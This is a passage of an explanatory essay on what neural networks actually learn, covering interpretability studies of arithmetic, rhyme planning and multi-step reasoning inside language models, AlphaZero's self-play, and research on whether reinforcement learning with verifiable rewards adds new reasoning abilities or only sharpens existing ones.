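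The training data must also include positions where shortcuts fail. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 110,000 games between expert players, and it made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested networks by occasionally replacing their chosen move with another legal one. The network trained on random games kept making legal moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on expert games failed immediately. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain few of the unusual positions where shortcuts fail. But the expert dataset was also far smaller, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of game type and dataset size.

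More examples also help networks generalise. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the training data covered about a quarter of the table of all possible combinations, removing another percentage point lengthened the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Regular rules were easier to learn than irregular ones, but a short formula did not guarantee success. Even when trained on 95 per cent of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks memorised the examples and never learned the rule. They did learn a rule that switched between division and subtraction depending on whether y was odd.

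Another influence is weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's parameters slightly at each training step. It penalises memorised answers if they require larger parameters than the general method does, so it may be one source of the preference for simple functions. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar restraint. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, but their million-step run on division succeeded without it.

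Finally, the network needs enough steps to carry out the rule, as the parity experiments showed. If the network cannot output intermediate states, gradient descent has to produce a method that fits into a few layers, and in the experiments those methods often worked only on inputs like the training examples.

### What small networks leave open

The addition network is a counterexample to the claim that training on data can only produce stored associations, but we can't infer from it how often larger networks learn algorithms. Nanda and colleagues note that their network used one circuit for one task, that analyzing it took a lot of manual work, and that large models contain many more circuits for much harder tasks.

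The training also differed from that of a language model. The addition network went through the same 3,830 pairs up to 40,000 times, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text only a few times. Othello-GPT had 25 million parameters for one board game. A large model has to use the same parameters for arithmetic, grammar, chess and everything else in its data. This could favour general methods, because they need fewer parameters, or crude ones, because so few parameters are available for each task.

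Text also mixes many rules with facts that follow no rule, and the experimenter does not know in advance which quantities to look for. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the circles because the mathematics of modular addition was familiar. Researchers also knew the rule for multiplication, but they misread the network until someone tried the right transformation. Finding out whether a large language model adds on a circle requires examining that model's internal computations.

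## What has been found inside large trained networks

Researchers who examine a network trained on photographs or web text start with its individual units. They collect the inputs that activate a unit, guess from these what it detects, and trace its connections to other units.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and the connections between them. One neuron that becomes active for cars gets its main inputs from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and the connections are weighted towards windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A neuron for dog heads takes input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Both rely on the same simpler detectors for edges and curves.

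The car neuron finds a pattern in the narrow sense, since wheels tend to appear below windows in the training photographs. But the network recognizes a car in stages, by detecting its parts and combining them, rather than by comparing a new photograph with stored ones. It uses many of the same parts to recognize other objects.

In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team took this as a case of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. If networks generally work like this, studying single neurons won't explain much.

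### How a language model copies a name

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit that continues repeated text. It needs two attention heads, each a separate attention calculation within a layer. For example, the text might be "Mr Quennel shut the gate. Mr", with each word treated as one token. In an early layer, one head records at every position which token came just before. The position of "Quennel" therefore carries the information "comes after Mr". In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Mr" searches for positions with that information, finds "Quennel" and raises its probability as the next token.

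Unlike the phone keyboard in Doctorow's example, an induction head can complete a pair of words that has appeared only once, in the prompt, even if the surname is invented. Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by testing models on repeated strings of random tokens, where associations learned from the training data would not help. Some heads also matched similar words, such as a word and its translation.

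Models with a single layer never developed the circuit, because one of its heads has to work after the other. Deeper models developed it during a short period early in training, just as they became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models without the per-position networks that normally end each layer, removing induction heads removed most of that ability. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence linking induction heads to the ability.

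### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, a language model can often complete a new example correctly without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Copying from the prompt explains some of it, but not cases where the right answer doesn't appear there.

In some networks, a single pass carries out a learning procedure of its own. Suppose a prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) that follow a rule y = w·x, with a different w in every prompt, and then a new x. Ordinary training could start from w = 0 and take one gradient step on the squared error ½Σ(w·x_i − y_i)². The result is w = ηΣy_i x_i, so the prediction for the new x is

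w·x = η Σ y_i (x_i·x).

An attention layer without softmax can compute the same thing. It compares the new x with each earlier x_i, and adds up the values y_i weighted by those comparisons. With η = 1/5, the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 → ?" gives (3 × 4 + 6 × 8)/5 = 12. The prompt "1 → 5, 2 → 10, 4 → ?" gives (5 × 4 + 10 × 8)/5 = 20. The same fixed parameters triple a number in one case and multiply it by five in the other. (One step is exact here because η suits these inputs. In general it gives an approximation.)

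In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained small attention networks on such tasks and found that some ended up with parameters matching this construction. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* that the predictions of trained transformers resembled gradient descent or exact least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the examples.

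These networks were trained only on regression problems, so we can't infer that a language model does the same when it translates a word. But gradient descent on the training data produced a procedure that finds the pattern in each new prompt, which complicates the idea that training finds the patterns and the finished network then applies them.

### Tracing a computation

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of mixed neurons by replacing part of the model with a transcoder, a second network that is easier to read. They train it to reproduce the outputs of the small networks that process each position separately. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had up to 30 million units. Besides penalising errors in the outputs, the loss penalises having many units active at once, so only about a hundred are active at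 each token. The units are the features, which researchers label by reading the passages that activate them.

For a particular prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph. The link from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection. The weights arriving at t add up to its input. If a "Texas" feature had activity 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it would contribute 2. To keep the arithmetic this simple, the method takes the original model's attention weights as given and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output is off. Software then removes the weaker parts of the graph, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. People group the remaining features by hand.

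The graph is only a hypothesis, because the replacement could reach the same output by a different method. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The correct answer is little evidence of how the model found it, since a similar sentence may have been in the training data. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

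When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it answered with something that was not a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer.

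But the graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin". So the model used a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time, and both made the same answer more likely. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Haiku also completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end, because a language model produces one token at a time.

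These features also influenced the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features supported the word "like", which leads into a comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The researchers also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of them. In the carrot poem, changing the features had an effect only when the change was made at the line break.

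Training to predict the next token can explain why a model would learn to plan rhymes. A human poet's choice of rhyme affects the words before it, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems. In the others, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

### 36 + 59

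Haiku adds two-digit numbers by two routes at once. For 36 + 59, one route uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which supports answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct sum. Combining the routes this way gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

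When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, but had learned to add separately, as a by-product of predicting answers.

The last-digit route is a memorised table, and it might count as pattern matching in Chang and colleagues' sense, since replacing 36 with 46 doesn't change the last digit of a sum. But the model also uses the table outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That reference contains no plus sign or request to add anything, but to predict the year, the model has to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the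 predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Heuristics or trigonometry

Two other studies of arithmetic in language models seem to contradict each other. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the neurons that matter most for arithmetic and found that each one follows a simple rule. For instance, a neuron might become active when one of the numbers lies in a certain range, and then make a set of possible answers more likely. Combined in no particular order, these rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

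In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent each whole number as a point on something like a spiral. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and several others go round in circles, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by rotation, much like the small networks trained on modular addition, and supported this by replacing internal values with ones calculated from the spiral.

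On the circle of period 10, each step is 36°, so the number 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to a full turn plus 180°, the angle of 5. On the circle of period 100, each step is 3.6°, so 36 sits at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the angle of 95.

| Question | Bag of heuristics | Trigonometric addition |
|---|---|---|
| What did the researchers examine? | Mainly single neurons | Mainly the representation of whole numbers |
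| How does the model find the last digit of 36 + 59? | Neurons for certain endings support answers such as 95 | Rotation on the circle of period 10 leads to 5 |
| How does it find the size of the sum? | Neurons for certain ranges support answers in the nineties | The steady part and the circle of period 100 lead to about 95 |
| What was the main test? | Whether the combined rules account for the model's answers | Whether values calculated from the spiral can replace the model's own |

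I think the two accounts partly describe the same thing. If a neuron's input is a wave of period 10 that peaks at 5, and the neuron is active only when the wave is above some threshold, then it is active for sums ending in 5. With a slower wave, it is active for sums in a certain range. So neurons that look like separate rules of thumb may all be computed from the same circles. The small rules in Othello-GPT raised a similar problem.

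The accounts disagree about whether anything coordinates the rules. If the neurons are independent, accuracy should fall where few of them apply, and the errors need not be regular. If they all depend on one rotation, a small shift on a circle should change the answers to many problems in the same way. The Haiku results do not settle the question, because that model combines an approximate calculation with a table for the last digit. Different models may also use different methods, as the small networks did.

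### The hidden middle step in newer models

The leading results from 2026 use a simpler tool on newer models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an internal state tends to make the model say, now or later. If h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ and h_final is the state after the last layer, the lens uses the matrix

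J_ℓ = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ].

This matrix measures how much a small change at layer ℓ changes the final state, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions. Multiplying h_ℓ by the matrix and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", without changing the rest of the state, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

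In tests on 50 two-step questions, the researchers swapped the model's middle step for a random alternative. The matching new answer became the model's top choice in 54 per cent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "ant" direction worked only because it already contained some trace of "6". Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

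Longer calculations spread over more layers. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down any steps, the lens showed 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42, then the answer, 49. A separate experiment that altered the model's internal states at different depths confirmed the order.

Other experiments tested how widely the model can use one representation. Exchanging the representation of "France" for that of "China" made the model give the answers for China to questions about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best on countries and poorly on number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere, or its working representation of a number does not match the direction for the number's name.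 The second would fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's spiral.

The model doesn't use these word-like representations for everything. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. When its representation of "Spanish" was replaced with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active of these representations reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero. The model could still write fluently, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

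This gives some support to the narrow reading for part of what the model does. The model learned to continue Spanish passages in Spanish from a huge amount of text, and doing so may need little more than associations between words. But computation outside the word-like representations can be more complicated. The same model breaks lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters, and no number words appear in the lens while it does so.

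The lens misses concepts that take more than one token to name. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also reports that some positions in the text add noise to the average, and presents a version that finds middle steps more reliably. Anthropic ran most of these experiments on its own models, whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect, but it has released the code and a demonstration on open models.

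Newer models seem to do more computation that doesn't appear in their written output. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### How much of a network researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published cases from these successes. They call the cases existence proofs, and add that even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. So we know that Haiku can plan a rhyme and combine two facts, but not what share of its answers it produces in these ways. The method may also work best on prompts with a clear middle step.

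The replacement model is a rough copy. For an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. The corrections remove these mismatches for a single prompt, but nobody can interpret them. Because the method takes attention weights as given, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. When Haiku was prompted for the opposite of "small", one crucial step worked by changing where the model attended, so the graph missed it. Larger graphs also fit poorly in memory, which is partly why *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features in the similar graphs it uses to trace planning.

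Two leading teams no longer treat a full description as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team reports moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with a more direct use. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has also shifted, mostly towards work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped find the car circuit and now thinks his team misread it. No later neuron uses the supposed hidden car signal from the dog neurons, so the network was not storing it there. He found that at least 99 per cent of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, if each neuron's positive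 and negative activity are counted separately.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion study he co-wrote, also finds that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. If this is right, researchers may not need transcoders. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine, because knowing what each neuron detects doesn't explain how the model adds.

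There may also be limits to how short such an account can be. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, calls an algorithm succinct for a program of size n if the algorithm's size is at most f(n), where f(n)/n goes to zero as n grows. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less. If each description yields one program, fewer than one program in 2⁸⁹⁹ has such a description. This share tends to zero as programs get larger. Seiller concludes that we should not expect a generic setting of a large network's parameters to have a succinct algorithm.

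Trained networks are not typical settings, however. Gradient descent selects them for performance on highly structured data, and the networks that generalise often compress well. The count also assumes a fixed procedure that turns each algorithm into a single program, but one short algorithm can have many long implementations. Seiller's own example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, where programs can compute the remainders in different ways.

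The argument is stronger for facts. The model may use a general procedure to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but no short rule gives the capital of every state, so a complete description of the model has to include the list of capitals.

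## What practice in an environment adds to a model

The networks examined so far learned from fixed sets of examples. The "simulation" half of the description is about practice in simulated environments. AlphaZero, which started with random moves and taught itself chess, fits that half about as well as any system can.

### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop in which a network suggests moves, a search improves on the suggestions, and training brings the network closer to the results of the search. For a board position s, the network computes

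(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p gives each move a probability, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

The search plays out possible continuations on a simulated board, many times over. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest score

Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves in the position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. Here is an example with c = 1 and made-up numbers:

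| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | −0.2 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.10 |

The network rated move A highest, but A has led to poor positions, so the search tries B next. After 100 trials, it might have tried A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times. The program then picks its actual move at random with probabilities π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). It chooses moves for the other side in the same way.

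When the game is over, the rules supply the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to lower

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

on the positions from the game. The first term corrects the estimate of the result. If the network had estimated 0.3 and the player lost, this term would be 1.69. The middle term pulls the network's probabilities towards the proportions from the search. In the example it is 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the two matched exactly. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the search better too, and the search then gives the network better moves to learn from.

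Silver and colleagues trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost the same settings. After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves.

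### The board is simulated, but the strategy is learned

Only the chessboard is simulated, and the program that runs it determines just which moves are legal and who has won. The network learns everything else about how to play chess and stores it in its parameters.

The finished network is also more than a record of strategies that worked, because it has learned a function that applies to positions in general. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in all, while chess has more than 10⁴⁰. A few moves after the opening, a new game has usually reached a position that never came up in training. The network still gives useful probabilities and values there, while a table of tried moves would have no entry.

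That function might consist of general principles, many rules of thumb, or both, and good match results don't show which. It certainly has gaps. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on LessWrong, describes chess positions that beginners understand but Stockfish misjudges. Leela Chess Zero, which is modelled on AlphaZero, does no better on them. Strong players rarely reach such positions, so self-play may offer little practice in them.

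People also disagree about how original AlphaZero's strategies were. According to Silver and Sutton, it discovered fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human chess has kept much the same strength and style. It describes the main lessons as pushing the h-pawn a little more often and worrying a little less about sacrificing pawns.

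Silver and colleagues found that during training, AlphaZero discovered and frequently played all 12 of the openings that people play most often online. It found them in hours, without examples, while people had worked them out over centuries. So a lack of novelty in its chess may only mean that people had already found many of the good moves.

### Practice with an answer key

Developers of language models use a related method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem. A program then checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one.

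In GRPO, a common version of the method, the model makes a group of attempts y_1, …, y_G at a problem x and receives rewards r_1, …, r_G. Each attempt then gets an "advantage",

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and the basic update is

θ ← θ + η Σ A_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x).

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write the right solutions and less likely to write the wrong ones.

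An answer key is a simulated environment only in a loose sense. Unlike AlphaZero, the language model also has no search to improve on what it proposes. AlphaZero can use search to find a better move than its network suggested, then train the network to play it, even in a game that it goes on to lose. The language model can only reinforce solutions that it happened to write itself, so practice may merely make it more consistent at what it could already do.

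### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after such training. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

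1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 per cent for k = 1 and 92 per cent for k = 256.

Training can raise a model's pass@k at small k while lowering it at large k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, and its pass@256 is nearly 100 per cent. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 90 per cent but lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

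Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 mathematics competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
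| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on new problems when it had one attempt at each, but with 256 attempts the original model solved more of them. The researchers saw similar reversals in other models, in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

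A model can get the right final answer by luck if it makes enough attempts, so the researchers read the solutions. They looked at 25 of the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and the original model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The original model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

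They concluded that this kind of training makes the model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did better, raising pass@k at every k they tested.

Whether a solution was "already there" depends on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually include a correct solution. Likewise, a player choosing at random among 30 moves each turn would find a particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ tries, but nobody would say that AlphaZero merely made the random player more reliable. A limit of 256 or 1,024 attempts is realistic for a language model, but it isn't a natural boundary between new abilities and old ones.

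### Replies from later experiments

One reply is that the training was too short. The ProRL project of 2025 is the best-known attempt to train for longer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists longer, carefully controlled training among the methods that can expand the range of problems a model solves. But longer training alone isn't enough, since pass@256 kept falling through all 450 steps in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

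*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that fall. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a training problem and one succeeds. Its success rate is then probably near 1 in 8, so it is already practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can't improve pass@256, but it still makes the model favour a few solutions at the expense of others. In their experiment, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised average pass@1 on two sets of difficult problems from 37.3 to only 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

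The researchers then tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost more problems than it gained, so the total it could solve fell. Luck can explain some of the apparent gains. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and it may then succeed in the next 256 attempts without having learned anything.

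In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult problems rose above the original model's. The model had no correct solutions to imitate. Training only made it less likely to repeat its wrong ones, which made other solutions more likely.

They built a training method on this idea. Given 256 attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the original model solved 16, the model trained with GRPO solved 14, and the model trained with the new method solved 19. On the other three sets of problems, the new method's pass@256 score was within half a percentage point of the original model's. The new method prevented the usual losses, but the evidence that it added abilities comes mostly from a few very hard problems.

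With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, because all the rewards are 0, so they equal their mean and every advantage is 0. To get round this, Cai and colleagues trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This doesn't show what practice can do on its own, because some of the gain must have come from the teacher, although 20 solutions a round is very little teaching.

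### What has to be there beforehand

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial model saw in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by controlling every stage of training. Reinforcement learning produced real gains, up to 42 per cent in pass@128, when the tasks were slightly harder than those in pretraining. The gains disappeared when pretraining had already covered the tasks or when the tasks were far beyond it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning reliably expands what a model can solve only if the model has enough latent ability from pretraining.

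*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how more reliable steps can lead to a new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it completes the solution about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts. The model has only improved at steps it could already perform, but it now solves problems that were practically out of reach. On this account, the two sides of the dispute are partly describing the same change, one at the level of single steps and the other at the level of whole problems.

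Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as reasoning behaviours built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible because a network can acquire some new features and keep others unchanged. A feature that gains a role in reasoning during training may also have been assembled from existing parts.

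*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) goes further and concludes that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. It trained models on synthetic programming puzzles and on writing code to simulate bouncing balls. The models made little progress for a long time, then suddenly began to solve the training problems. This happened with models of different sizes and from different developers, although one of them later collapsed when training continued.

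The size of the model and the kind of task matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on AIME problems, a model with seven billion parameters fell behind its original version at high k, but one with 32 billion stayed ahead at every k tested. After training, both models solved more logic puzzles than their original versions, even with many attempts allowed. Such puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics problems, so the models had more left to learn.

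The general claim that practice only sharpens existing abilities is therefore too strong. It accurately describes many ordinary mathematics training runs, particularly those with small models. It fits less well when training concentrates on problems slightly too hard for the model, and when the model already knows the steps but can't yet combine them.

The losses at large k can matter in practice, because a system that generates many candidate solutions for a checker needs only one to be right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems the model solves only occasionally. Training that eliminates these occasional successes can make the whole system worse, even if it makes the network look better on its own.

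### From practised tasks to new ones

AlphaZero's learning algorithm carries over from one game to another much better than its networks do. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. This is partly because each network practised only one game. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which DeepMind trained agents on many games in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agents could then play games they had not practised, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag, with decent strategies on their first attempt.

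Researchers can test language models for transfer within a single kind of puzzle. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5, 4 and 2 and the target is 16, one solution is (3 + 5) × (4 − 2). Each part of the expression is a smaller task that can recur in other puzzles. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, including some whose solutions had a structure absent from their training.

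The models learned balanced expressions like the one above before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on those with the nesting on the right, such as 5 + (4 × (3 + 2)). To write that expression from left to right, a model has to produce the 5 and the 4 before 3 + 2, which is calculated first. The equivalent expression ((3 + 2) × 4) + 5 lets it write the steps in the order they are calculated. This may explain some of the difficulty. If so, a model can know an operation without being able to use it everywhere.

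*Composition-RL* (2026) tested composition by joining pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that a model needs the answer to one to solve the other. Models that practised on these pairs also improved on chains of three problems. A model with four billion parameters got 69 per cent of the chains right, compared with 40 per cent after practice on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters got 78 per cent right after practice on pairs and 58 per cent after practice on single problems.

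Transfer is much weaker when the new task needs an operation the model has never practised. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised building search trees, which arrange numbers so that a program can find them quickly. The test was to build a similar tree for points on a plane, which also requires dividing the points along one dimension. Practice on the simpler trees helped little, and it gave only a modest improvement when researchers presented the practised task as a realistic story.

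Even successful transfer can be hard to interpret. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that reinforcement learning on other subjects improved mathematics scores. It concludes that the model must already have had much of the mathematical ability, since training without any mathematics could bring it out. The improvement could also mean that the model had learned a general skill.

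*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that an additional stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning can teach missing skills from data, which reinforcement learning can then combine and strengthen. This division of labour fits most of these results. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay*, adding such a stage improved performance on hard unfamiliar tasks by 10.8 per cent over reinforcement learning alone, with the same amount of computing.

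### Learning from the world itself

Silver and Sutton argue that practice has to move beyond both simulators and answer keys. Human data can't contain theorems that nobody has proved, and an agent that imitates human thought inherits human mistakes. In their example, an agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and more reasoning in the same terms would not have corrected it. People overcame such ideas by making predictions and testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI agents must do the same.

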